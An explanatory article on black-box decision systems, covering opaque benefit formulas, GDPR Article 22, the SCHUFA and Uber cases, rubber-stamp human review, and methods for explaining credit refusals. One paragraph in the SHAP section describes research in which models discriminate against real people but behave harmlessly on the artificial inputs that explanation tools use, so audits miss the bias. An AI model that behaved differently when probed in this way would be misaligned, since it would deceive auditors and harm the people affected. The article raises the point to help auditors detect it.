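# Black-box decision systems: the risks of no explanation, no alternatives, no way to influence and no override

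## What a black-box decision system is and what it can leave out

A route planner shows a driver one route on a map and an arrival time. It gives no reason for choosing that road over the motorway, and it may offer no second route. The driver can still take a different road, and a bad route adds ten minutes to the trip. People who apply for a loan, claim a disability benefit or lose a social media account can face the same kind of system with much more at stake and no way to override its decision.

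A black-box decision system settles or strongly shapes a decision, but the people who use it or are affected by it cannot see or do not understand how it works. Many such systems only make recommendations, but these can still largely determine the outcome, as when a loan officer approves nearly every application above a certain score and refuses nearly every one below it. A fixed formula that outsiders cannot see or change also qualifies, so the system does not have to use machine learning.

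Engineers were the first to use the term "black box". Harvard Design Magazine traces it to the Royal Air Force's bomber command in the Second World War, where black boxes were primitive computers that guided night raids. The mathematician Norbert Wiener then used it in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, for systems whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings are inaccessible. The term's use in policy comes from *The Black Box Society* (2015), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's book about secret algorithms in finance and on the internet. Pasquale treated disclosure as only a first step, and argued that the key decisions of powerful firms should also be fair, free of discrimination and open to criticism.

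### Where the opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or agency hides its method to hold off competitors, stop people from gaming the result, or escape scrutiny. The second is lack of technical knowledge, since people who cannot read code cannot understand it even when it is public. The third is the complexity of the model itself. A machine-learning model can combine so many learned quantities that even the engineer who trained it, with full access to the code, cannot follow how they produce a particular output.

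The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one source can leave the others untouched. A court order ends secrecy but doesn't help a reader who knows no statistics. Hired experts can help that reader, but neither they nor a court order will make an intractable model easy to follow. For that, the builder needs a simpler model or a separate method for explaining the one in use.

A system that uses only simple arithmetic can be just as opaque to the people it affects. Through Medicaid, a public health programme, Idaho pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live in their communities. Each year an assessor completes two assessments of each person and enters the results into a computer, which calculates the person's budget for the year. In 2012 many budgets fell sharply. Ritchie Eppink, the recipients' lawyer, told a US Senate committee what followed in *Testimony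 of Ritchie Eppink* (2023). The budget of one client, Matthew S., fell from $52,000 to $34,000 without explanation. When Eppink asked how the state's health department turned assessments into dollars, its attorneys replied that the system was a "trade secret". Within weeks of the lawsuit, a federal court ordered the department to disclose the system, which was a set of formulas in the hidden cells of a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet.

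That order addressed the secrecy, but overcoming the lack of technical knowledge took three experts and more than $40,000. The experts found that over two thirds of the records compiled for the formulas contained errors or gaps, did not match the agency's own systems, or were not believable. The court concluded that the formulas would never produce an adequate budget for about 15% of people, and in 2016 it ruled the system unconstitutional. Replacing it has been slow. In November 2024, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho appointed a special master (an outside official who assists the judge), the two sides were still trying to select a new budget tool.

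One finding fits none of Burrell's three sources. When Eppink's team questioned the department's officials under oath, each said a colleague could explain the cuts, until the referrals led back to someone already questioned. The department did not have the reason, although nobody was hiding it and a person could have understood the spreadsheet. Arkansas had a similar problem with its own home-care formula. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a briefing by lawyers for the people who lost care, the formula sorted each person into one of 23 groups, each with a set number of hours of care. The state admitted in court documents that it had lost the data on which it based those hours, so it could no longer show where the numbers came from, even though a table with 23 rows is a very simple decision system.

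According to STAT News (2020), Stanford's medical centre used a rules-based formula in December 2020 to set the order in which thousands of medical workers would receive the Covid-19 vaccine, based on their age, their job and public health guidance. The formula favoured doctors and administrators who worked remotely over residents, the doctors in training who saw patients every day. The journalist Karen Hao told Marketplace that the algorithm was "just a set of rules that were codified into numbers". Government Technology reported that one rule gave employees points for age. Anyone who could see that rule would recognise that it didn't help young residents.

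### The four safeguards

A black-box decision system can leave out any of four safeguards, or all of them.

An **explanation** is a true account of why the system gave this output in this case, in a form its recipient can use. For example, a letter could have explained to Matthew S. which of his answers changed his budget by $18,000 and what was different from the year before. Saying only that the budget was "based on your assessment" would not count as an explanation, nor would a plausible story that did not match the arithmetic.

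**Alternatives** are two or more acceptable options, or another way to get the same service. A route planner that shows three sensible routes offers alternatives, and so does a benefits office that keeps a staffed counter open beside its online form.

**Influence** is the power to change what the system does next, through settings, feedback or corrected data. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) gives the example of a thermostat, which shows residents the current temperature and lets them choose a new one that the heating then keeps.

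An **override** is a person's power to replace the system's output before or while it takes effect. Lifts nearly always run automatically, but they have controls that let a firefighter take one over.

A system can provide some of these four things and lack others. In the design Shneiderman recommends for a bedside pump, a patient in pain can squeeze a trigger for more medication and find out why the pump limits the dose, but can't override the limit. A phone camera's autofocus sometimes settles on a bush instead of the person standing behind it. The user can tap the face to move the focus, but can't find out why the camera focused on the bush. A route planner can offer three alternative routes without taking into account any report a driver sends about a closed bridge.

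In Idaho, department staff could change an automated budget, and they raised more than 60% of those they reviewed. But the department had no written criteria for an increase and did not explain the original cut to recipients. The court found this human review insufficient and ruled against the system. Anyone judging a product therefore has to check for each safeguard separately, because even a strong form of one is little evidence that the others are present.

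Unlike an override, an **appeal** comes after the decision. It is a request for someone with the power to change the decision to review it. The person affected might then want recourse or contestability. **Recourse** is what the person could change about their situation to get a different decision in future, such as paying off a credit card before applying again. **Contestability** is the person's ability to show that the decision already made was wrong, for example because the card belonged to somebody else. An appeal tends to be of little use without an explanation of the decision. Idaho's notices made it very difficult for recipients to work out why their budgets had fallen, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho found that this left them unable to challenge the cuts effectively.

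### Whose safeguard it is

Such a system involves three parties. The **affected person** is the one the system makes decisions about, and may never use it. The **operator** works with the system, as a pilot, caseworker or loan officer does. The **deployer** is the organisation that puts the system into use and is responsible for it. A driver using a route planner is both operator and affected person, which is one reason black-box navigation is relatively low-risk.

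In Idaho the roles fell to different people. Matthew S. needed the reason for his $18,000 cut and a way to dispute it. The state's assessor noted that he would lose independence and skills if his services were reduced, and an operator who can foresee such harm needs the authority to act on it. The department needed to know how the formula worked across everyone, including that its data underrepresented one of the state's most populous regions. Neither a report on this regional bias nor a good letter explaining Matthew's cut would have given both him and the department what they needed.

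Operators who can override a system may do so too rarely or too often. **Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. **Algorithm aversion** is the tendency to reject an algorithm, often after seeing it err, even when it does better than people. **Trust** is an attitude towards a system, while **reliance** is acting on its output, and either can exist without the other. A caseworker may distrust a risk score but follow it every time because managers only question decisions that depart from it.

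### Automation and control as separate scales

An older approach places automation on a single scale. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels. At the lowest, a person does everything. At the next three, the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then one suggestion. Higher up, it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and then, one level above, unless the person vetoes it in time. Beyond that it acts first and reports afterwards, then reports only on request, and at the top it acts alone and ignores the person. As automation increases, the person loses safeguards in a fixed order, with alternatives going early, then the veto, and finally information. The six levels that car makers use for self-driving, from no automation to full autonomy, follow the same logic.

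Shneiderman objects to putting human control and computer automation at opposite ends of one line, because that forces designers to trade one for the other. He uses two axes instead, one for how much the computer does and one for how much control people have, and argues that a good design can often score high on both. A phone camera, for example, adjusts aperture and focus and compensates for a shaking hand, while the user frames the shot, chooses the mode and corrects the result. He illustrates each combination of high and low with a different design for pain relief.

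| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose; a lock of 6 to 10 minutes prevents overdosing | The patient squeezes the trigger; sensors and machine learning choose a suitable dose, and staff monitor the pumps centrally |
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | A machine chooses the doses from the time of day, activity and body sensors |

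The bottom right design fails because body sensors do not register how much pain the patient feels. The patient does know, and having control lets them bring that knowledge into the decision.

Shneiderman thinks some devices should have high automation and little human control. Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and implanted defibrillators are examples, because they must act before a person could. Such devices need extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring once they are in wide use. He also warns against both too much automation and too much human control. His example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, which the user manual did not mention. Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes, so an override is sometimes the wrong thing to provide. For this reason, a jet's reverse thrusters engage only when a sensor in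 the landing gear indicates that the plane is on the ground, and a self-cleaning oven keeps its door locked above 600 degrees Fahrenheit.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the field, still presents the separation of automation from control as Shneiderman's key insight. He is a little harsh on his opponents, though. He reads the levels of automation as implying that full automation is the goal, even in the refined version that Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000. As *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes it, that version splits the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, with a separate level for each. A designer could use it to automate the gathering almost completely and leave the decision to a person. The same paper calls Shneiderman's framework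 "programmatic", and the framework does set a direction without providing a way to measure where a product falls within it. He listed objective measures of control and autonomy as future work.

A larger difficulty for benefits, credit and account suspensions is that "human control" does not specify which human. Shneiderman's most convincing examples are cameras, thermostats, lifts and ovens, where the person at the controls is also affected by the result. A benefits system could give its caseworkers every control they asked for and give the claimant none. His 2021 essay on the same theme has the same limit. In it, he praises apps that show routes on a map and suggests that a good visual control panel can make explanations unnecessary. That may well be right for a driver, but a claimant who has just received a refusal has no panel to look at.

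### Why builders leave safeguards out

Builders have respectable reasons for omitting some of these safeguards. Some decisions must be made too quickly for certain safeguards to work, since nobody could approve an airbag's release in time. Safeguards also cost money, because staff must be paid to write reasons and review cases, often by agencies already short of money for the service itself. Arkansas argued that its new assessment made decisions more consistent. Its assessors used to have wide leeway over hours of care, which the state called ripe for favouritism, and a spokesperson described the new assessment as "much more objective". Recipients replied that the state had shown no evidence of such bias. Trade secrets protect a vendor's investment, and one publisher withdrew its assessment from Idaho rather than risk letting recipients see a manual that it sold for $130. Builders can also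 reasonably fear gaming wherever a published rule would tell a spammer or fraudster exactly what to change. Some doubt that people would use the safeguards well, and the evidence that statistical prediction often beats human judgment gives them some support.

Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor whose system Arkansas adopted, defended its opacity in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. He agreed that most people could not easily understand the algorithm but did not see this as a problem: "My washing machine isn't simple." In the same article, Eppink argued that a system too complex for the people it affects is not serving its purpose. Fries's comparison is weaker than it seems. A washing machine's owner can do without an explanation because she can choose the cycle, stop the machine, check whether the clothes are clean and buy another brand next time. Someone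 who depends on state home care cannot choose a different formula. Fries had advised giving people some room to adjust the results and phasing in any changes for those already receiving care, but he said Arkansas did not listen.

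## Finding out where a decision is really made

Anyone building or judging a black-box decision system should first trace a decision from the input data to its effect on the affected person, and find the step that determines the outcome. An override is useless at a step where the outcome can no longer change, and an explanation of the wrong step is misleading. Job titles are a poor guide to where the decision is made, since a loan officer may only be following a cut-off score.

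### Tracing a decision step by step

A reviewer can start by listing every step in order, including those that come before the software runs, such as choosing the rule and collecting the data. For each step, the reviewer needs to find out who can stop or change the outcome, how long they have for each case, how often they intervene, and what happens if nobody acts. Staff can usually say who can intervene and how long they have. Counting interventions in the logs shows how often they happen, and leaving a test case untouched shows what happens if nobody acts.

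The table traces an invented bank that receives 1,000 applications a month with scores below its cut-off.

| Step | Who can change the outcome | Time per case | How often they do | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A credit agency compiles the applicant's file | The applicant, if they spot an error | Weeks, if they know to look | Rarely | The file goes to the scoring model |
| The model turns the file into a score | Nobody | Under a second | Never | The score goes to the bank |
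| The bank's software compares the score with the cut-off | The credit policy team, for all applicants at once | None | Twice a year | The software marks the application "refuse" |
| A loan officer looks at the marked application | The officer | Two minutes | 4 in 1,000 | The refusal goes out that evening |
| The applicant receives a letter | A complaints team, if the applicant writes in | 30 days | 1 in 1,000 | The refusal stands |

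A decision is really made at the earliest step after which the outcome almost never changes. At this bank, that step is the comparison of the score with the cut-off. Removing the loan officer would change four outcomes in 1,000, while moving the cut-off slightly could change hundreds. A useful explanation therefore has to cover the score and the cut-off, and a bank that wants a working override has to change the officer's step.

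The last column often matters most. If refusals wait for an officer's approval, a busy day creates a backlog, whereas if they go out unless an officer objects, some go out without anyone having read them. Both arrangements have "a human in the loop", and a deployer can switch between them by changing a single setting.

Sometimes the real decision is made before any individual case exists. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades from each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. Only the people who chose the method, months earlier, could have changed a student's grade.

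### Rating the stakes

Not every decision needs all four safeguards. How much protection a decision needs depends partly on how severe the harm from a wrong outcome would be, whether anyone can reverse the decision, how much time there is before it takes effect, and whether the affected person can go elsewhere.

| Decision | Severity | Reversibility | Time available | Can the person go elsewhere? |
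|---|---|---|---|---|
| A route suggestion | Minutes lost | The driver turns off | Seconds to minutes | Yes, any other road or app |
| An airbag's release | Injury or death | None | Milliseconds | No |
| A refused loan | A lost purchase or home | Partial, if the offer is still open | Hours to days | Only if other lenders use other scores |
| A suspended driver account | Lost income | The account returns, the lost earnings may not | Depends on the reason | Only if another platform has work |
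| A cut to home care | Lost health and independence | Often partial | Weeks | No |

Averaging the columns would be a mistake, because one very bad entry can be enough to create a serious risk. The time column mainly affects which safeguards are possible. An airbag, for example, deploys within milliseconds, which is too fast for anyone to override it. The last column is easy to misjudge because different providers may rely on the same system. If every bank buys its credit scores from the same agency, a borrower refused by one bank will have the same score at the next.

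Some rough arithmetic helps with the cost of human review. Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer catches, *h* the harm avoided by catching one, and *c* the cost of reviewing one case. Leaving aside the correct decisions that a reviewer spoils, review pays for itself when

*e* × *d* × *h* > *c*.

Suppose a review costs €5, 2% of decisions are wrong and the reviewer catches half of those errors. A hundred reviews then cost €500 and catch one error on average, so review is worthwhile only if an error does more than €500 of harm. A month without home care easily does that much harm, but a slow route never will. For route suggestions, post rankings and similar choices that people can undo in a moment, it is usually worth showing a list of alternatives but not paying for a human reviewer.

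A deployer making this calculation has an incentive to get it wrong, because it bears *c* itself, while most of *h* falls on the affected person and never appears in the deployer's accounts. This is one argument for setting a minimum by law.

### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, sets the EU's minimum standard for automated decisions. A French law of 1978 had already barred courts from basing judgments about a person's behaviour on automated processing alone. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three conditions that must all be met for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest "solely" on automated processing, and it must have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The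 regulation's own examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment with no human involvement. Most targeted advertising falls below that threshold.

Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by national or EU law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the deployer must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions that use health data, ethnicity or other sensitive categories require explicit consent or a substantial public interest. Separate articles give people a right to information about the logic involved.

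In practice, the right to human intervention is closer to an appeal than to an override. A person can use it only once they know about the decision, and by then the lender has refused the loan or the bank has closed the account.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines of 2017, European data protection authorities said that human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if it is meaningful and "not a token review". A deployer therefore can't avoid the article by hiring someone just to approve the system's output. The authorities also read the article as a ban that binds the deployer whether or not the affected person objects.

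The European Commission proposed changing this in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would rewrite the ban as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even when a human could have taken it. The second change matters more, because lenders relying on the contract exception now face the objection that their staff could have assessed the application themselves, and the amendment would remove it.

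The amendment has not become law, and its prospects look poor. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that member states' first compromise text appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22. In June a joint draft report in the European Parliament largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position in October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes it as mainly about the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting.

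Talks between the institutions can begin only when Parliament has adopted a position. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expected it to do so in February 2027, but it may come later. *Digital Omnibus*, a December notice from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's negotiations have paused over a split inside its largest group, the centre-right EPP. For now, deployers in the EU have to meet Article 22 as it stands. In the United Kingdom, by contrast, the law has permitted most significant automated decisions since February 2026, subject to safeguards.

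### When the score is the decision

Article 22 is difficult to apply when one organisation does the calculation and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this problem on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked the agency what data it held on her and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

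The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every consumer loan application. The judges also said that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in protection. The lender could not explain the score because it did not know how the agency had calculated it, and the agency, which did know, would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22. The judges left the German court to decide whether national law validly authorised the scoring.

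The judges used this tracing procedure, looking past the party that signed the refusal to the step after which the outcome hardly ever changed. Rijo notes that before the ruling, lenders were responsible for such decisions and credit agencies could avoid responsibility, but now both can fall under the article.

The court gave no figure for "strongly", so a deployer has to judge from its own records whether its decisions depend that heavily on the score. In the invented bank, where officers approve four low-scoring applicants in 1,000, the score plainly determines the outcome. A lender that approves three in ten low scorers after looking at their income and savings can much more credibly claim to make its own decisions. The same question arises for any company that sells risk scores for tenants, job applicants or insurance customers, and calling the score "advisory" in the contract will not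 settle it.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, took a collective complaint from 171 Uber drivers to CNIL, France's data protection regulator. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says the complaint covered what Uber told its drivers, its transfers of their data outside the EU, and the automatic disconnection of drivers from the platform. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the case passed to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 over the information given to drivers and €290 million in July 2024 over the transfers. The fine for the disconnections, announced in August 2026, was €824,990,000.

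Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked how drivers drove and how customers rated them, and it suspended accounts flagged for possible fraud. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, Reuters) gives two examples of suspicious behavior: taking needless detours to inflate a fare, and accepting trips with no intention of completing them. Low ratings also led to suspension, and according to the Dutch regulator, persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

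Uber's system closed a driver's account when a flag or a low rating crossed a threshold. According to the Dutch data protection authority, nobody could stop the closure before it took effect, and the driver stayed blocked unless someone acted. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, records that Uber broke the ban on fully automated decisions and told drivers too little about them. Uber has since stopped both violations.

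Uber rejects the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never permanently closed those accounts without a person checking. It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivation for low ratings. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports the company's position slightly differently, saying that it no longer removes drivers permanently by automated means alone. The difference matters because "no longer" would imply that Uber once did so.

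Uber's defence of the temporary suspensions, as reported by Reuters, is about how long they lasted and does not claim that a person approved them. The open question is whether losing access for a short time affects a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The regulators' argument is stronger, because a few days without fares is a large loss to someone who lives on them. Uber also reportedly said that few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe losing their accounts over low ratings in 2021. But that figure covers only one year and one ground for deactivation, and it leaves out everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud. Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) notes that the authority has not published a total either.

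The fine reflects Uber's size more than the number of drivers. GDPR fines of this kind can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover, which for Uber was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The maximum was therefore about €1.78 billion, and the actual fine was roughly 1.85% of turnover. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, told Reuters it was preparing a claim for compensation.

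The decision doesn't stop a platform from scoring its drivers or removing bad ones. The rating of stakes suggests how it might do so. Drivers' ratings build up over weeks, so a person has plenty of time to review a driver's record before the platform closes the account. Suspected fraud can be more urgent and may sometimes justify an immediate suspension, but then the platform should have someone review it within hours and repay drivers it suspended wrongly.

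### Review in name only

Adding a reviewer would answer the complaint against Uber only if the reviewer actually examined the cases. In 2023, the American investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on a process at the health insurer Cigna in which a doctor approved every refusal. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off the mismatches in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to open a patient's file.

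Cigna replied that the software was a simple tool for paying routine claims faster, and that the checks did not deny anyone care because they came after treatment. The checks could still leave a patient with the bill. Patients sued in a federal court in California in 2023, and in 2025 the judge allowed part of their case to proceed, without deciding whether Cigna had broken the law.

A process chart would show Cigna's doctors making the decisions, but the logged time per case indicates that the software made them. Time per case is therefore the easiest check for an outsider, who can divide the reviewers' paid hours by the number of cases they closed and judge whether a competent person could read a file in that time. This check can rule out a real review when the time is very short, but it can't confirm that one took place.

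Reviewers can fail even when they have enough time. EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. Besides this automation bias, operators may feel unqualified to contradict a complex system, or may fear the consequences if they overrule it and it turns out to have been right. Some reviewers, like Ofqual's advisers, lack the power to change anything.

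The same paper gives the example of Durham's police force in England, which in 2017 introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say over who went to a rehabilitation programme, but frequently followed the rating. EDPS recommends that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is deciding on its own and design its oversight accordingly. This is a sensible default, but the Durham example is weak evidence that the officers' oversight failed, because they may have followed the tool when they agreed with it, and it would take an experiment to tell deference from agreement.

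### Planting known errors

The most direct experiment is to put cases with known errors into the reviewers' queue and count how many they correct. If a benefits agency plants 50 wrong refusals among several thousand ordinary ones and its reviewers catch three, their detection rate is 6%.

Fifty cases is a small sample, so the exact 95% interval for the true rate is wide, from roughly 1% to 17%. If the reviewers' true rate were 17%, they would catch three or fewer errors out of 50 only about one time in 40. If it were about 1%, they would catch three or more about as rarely. If the agency planted 200 errors and the reviewers caught 12, the rate would still be 6%, but the interval would narrow to roughly 3% to 10%. The agency hardly needs the larger test, though, because even at 17% the reviewers would miss five errors in six.

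The low detection rate also raises the cost of each error caught. If a review costs €5 and 2% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the errors costs €500 per error caught. At a detection rate of 6%, that rises to about €4,200. The agency is getting very little protection for its money, and should either fix the review or spend the money elsewhere.

Planted cases have to look like real ones and should contain the mistakes the system actually makes. Decisions reversed on appeal are a good source, but they over-represent people with the energy to appeal, so the agency should also take some sound cases and alter a single fact in each. Planted cases must remain a small share of the queue, or reviewers will notice that errors have become more common and check more carefully than usual. The agency should use copies of closed cases and intercept the results so that no real claimant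 is harmed. It also helps to ask reviewers afterwards whether they noticed the errors they let pass, because those who missed them need more time or better information, while those who noticed but said nothing need more authority.

Deployers often report a simpler statistic instead, the rate at which reviewers disagree with the system. A low rate alone can't show whether the system is accurate, as deployers claim, or reviewers are rubber-stamping its decisions, as critics claim. Suppose two agencies each review 10,000 decisions and overturn about 100. In one, the system makes 100 errors and the reviewers catch them all. In the other, it makes 1,700 errors and the reviewers catch 6% of them, or 102. Both have a disagreement rate of about 1%, but the second agency has let nearly 1,600 wrong decisions through.

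A high disagreement rate is no more reassuring. A reviewer who overturned every tenth case without reading it would disagree with the system 10% of the time and catch about 10% of the planted errors by luck. The agency should therefore also track a set of cases known to be correct and count how many the reviewers wrongly change. If reviewers overturn correct decisions as often as wrong ones, their changes are no better than chance. There is separate evidence on whether real officials do better than this when they overrule an algorithm.

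## Explaining a refusal of credit

At the invented bank, the comparison of a score with a cut-off settled almost every application, so explaining a refusal there means explaining the score. Real credit scores can draw on hundreds of factors. The methods for explaining them are easier to follow, and to check, on an invented formula with three:

points = income in thousands + 5 × years at current address − 20 × missed payments

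The bank approves anyone with at least 50 points. One applicant earns 42,000, has lived at her address for two years and has one missed payment on file. She scores 42 + 10 − 20 = 32, and the bank refuses her.

### Stating the main reasons

The oldest method is to list the factors that counted most against the applicant. US lenders have had to do this since the 1970s under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Regulation B implements. Regulation B requires specific reasons, so a lender cannot just say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or fell short of the qualifying score ("You scored 32 and needed 50").

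Lenders have some freedom to choose which reasons they list. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, accepts two comparisons in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. One is between the applicant's points on each factor and the average for all applicants. Suppose the average applicant earns 50,000, has lived at the same address for four years and has missed no payments, for a total of 70 points.

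| Factor | Applicant | Average applicant | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 42,000 | 50,000 | −8 |
| Years at address | 2 | 4 | −10 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −20 |
| Total score | 32 | 70 | −38 |

The letter would list missed payments, then length of residence, then income.

The other accepted comparison is with applicants who only just passed. Suppose they average an income of 55,000, two years at their address and 0.75 missed payments, which gives them a total of 50 points. Compared with them, the applicant loses 13 points on income, 5 on missed payments and none on her address. Income is now the main reason for the refusal, and length of residence is no longer a reason. Both lists of reasons are accurate, but this one is closer to what most refused applicants want to know. A lender should use the same comparison for everyone, because otherwise it could choose the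 less embarrassing list in each case.

The commentary requires the reasons to be factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a main one even if its link to creditworthiness looks odd. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether two years was too short. The CFPB also thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

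Complex models make this duty harder to meet, because a lender may not know which factors drove a score. In May 2022 the CFPB confirmed in a circular that lenders using complex algorithms still owed applicants specific reasons (CFPB, 2022). A second circular, published in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024), dealt with lenders that ticked reasons on the bureau's sample form that did not match the real ones. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*), without finding that complex models were exempt. Its grounds were general. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, even lawful guidance should be withdrawn unless it was needed to reduce the burden of compliance.

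The duty to state reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, and it still stands. The bureau amended Regulation B effective 21 July 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) do not affect the statement of reasons. However, the bureau has dropped most of its enforcement actions since February 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, so a lender that sends vague letters now runs less risk of federal action.

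### Dividing the score among the factors

The last column of the table is an example of feature attribution, which gives each factor a number so that the numbers add up to the gap between the applicant and the comparison. Subtraction is enough here because the formula only adds and subtracts, but it wouldn't be if the factors interacted.

Suppose the bank deducts a further 12 points from anyone who has both a missed payment and less than three years at their address. The applicant's score falls to 20, and it is no longer obvious which factor should take the blame for the extra 12 points. The usual answer comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to machine learning in 2017, in a method called SHAP. The Shapley value of factor *i* is

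φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where *n* is the number of factors and the sum runs over every group *S* of factors that leaves out *i*. The term *v(S)* is the score of someone who has the applicant's values for the factors in *S* and the average applicant's values for the rest.

The calculation starts with the average applicant, swaps in the real applicant's values one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change that each factor makes. If the address goes in before the missed payment, the address takes off 10 points and the missed payment takes off another 32. In the reverse order, the missed payment takes off 20 and the address 22. The averages are −16 for the address and −26 for the missed payment, while income is −8 in any order. They add up to −50, the difference between 70 and 20.

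The even split of the 12 points is a convention that treats every order alike. It does not establish that either factor caused half of the penalty. The result also depends on the choice of comparison, as the two lists of reasons did. With 20 factors, there are more than a million groups to evaluate, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

A more serious weakness is that the calculation can require scores for people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years at one address. Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built models that discriminated against real people but behaved harmlessly when the input looked artificial. The explanation methods, which test a model largely on artificial inputs, then reported harmless factors as the important ones. An auditor who suspects a lender of hiding something should therefore also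 compare the results of real applicants.

### Saying what would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. For example, the bank would have approved this applicant if her income had been 18,000 higher, since 60 + 10 − 20 = 50. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the method for automated decisions in 2017. It has become popular because it doesn't require access to the inside of the model and almost anyone can understand the result.

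The same refusal has many true counterfactuals. The bank would also have approved her with four more years at her address, with no missed payment, or with 8,000 more in income and two more years at the address. Software normally picks the "closest" counterfactual, but which one is closest depends on how the software's designer weighs a thousand in income against a year of residence. A lender can select the counterfactual that reveals least.

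Counterfactuals are mainly a tool for recourse, so the software has to leave out changes that nobody can make, such as becoming three years younger. It should also account for how one change causes another, which simple methods ignore. If the applicant gets her extra 18,000 by taking a job in another city, her years at the address fall to zero and her score is only 40. She would have needed to earn 70,000 to qualify. The bank could also raise its cut-off before she reapplies, so a letter giving such advice should state how long the bank will honour it.

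A bank can check a counterfactual by running it through the live system, which should approve the applicant with an income of 60,000 and refuse her with 59,000 if everything else is unchanged. Attributions need more checks. They should add up to the score gap they are meant to explain, and changing a factor listed as important should move the score. If the formula has no interactions, removing the missed payment should add exactly 20 points. Running these checks each month on a few hundred past refusals, with the live model and the data it used for each decision, would catch explanations that no longer match the system.

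### When the record is wrong

Suppose the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. The applicant's true score is 42 + 10 = 52, and the bank should have approved her. The advice to earn 18,000 more still describes the formula correctly, but she could spend years following it without learning that the refusal was a mistake.

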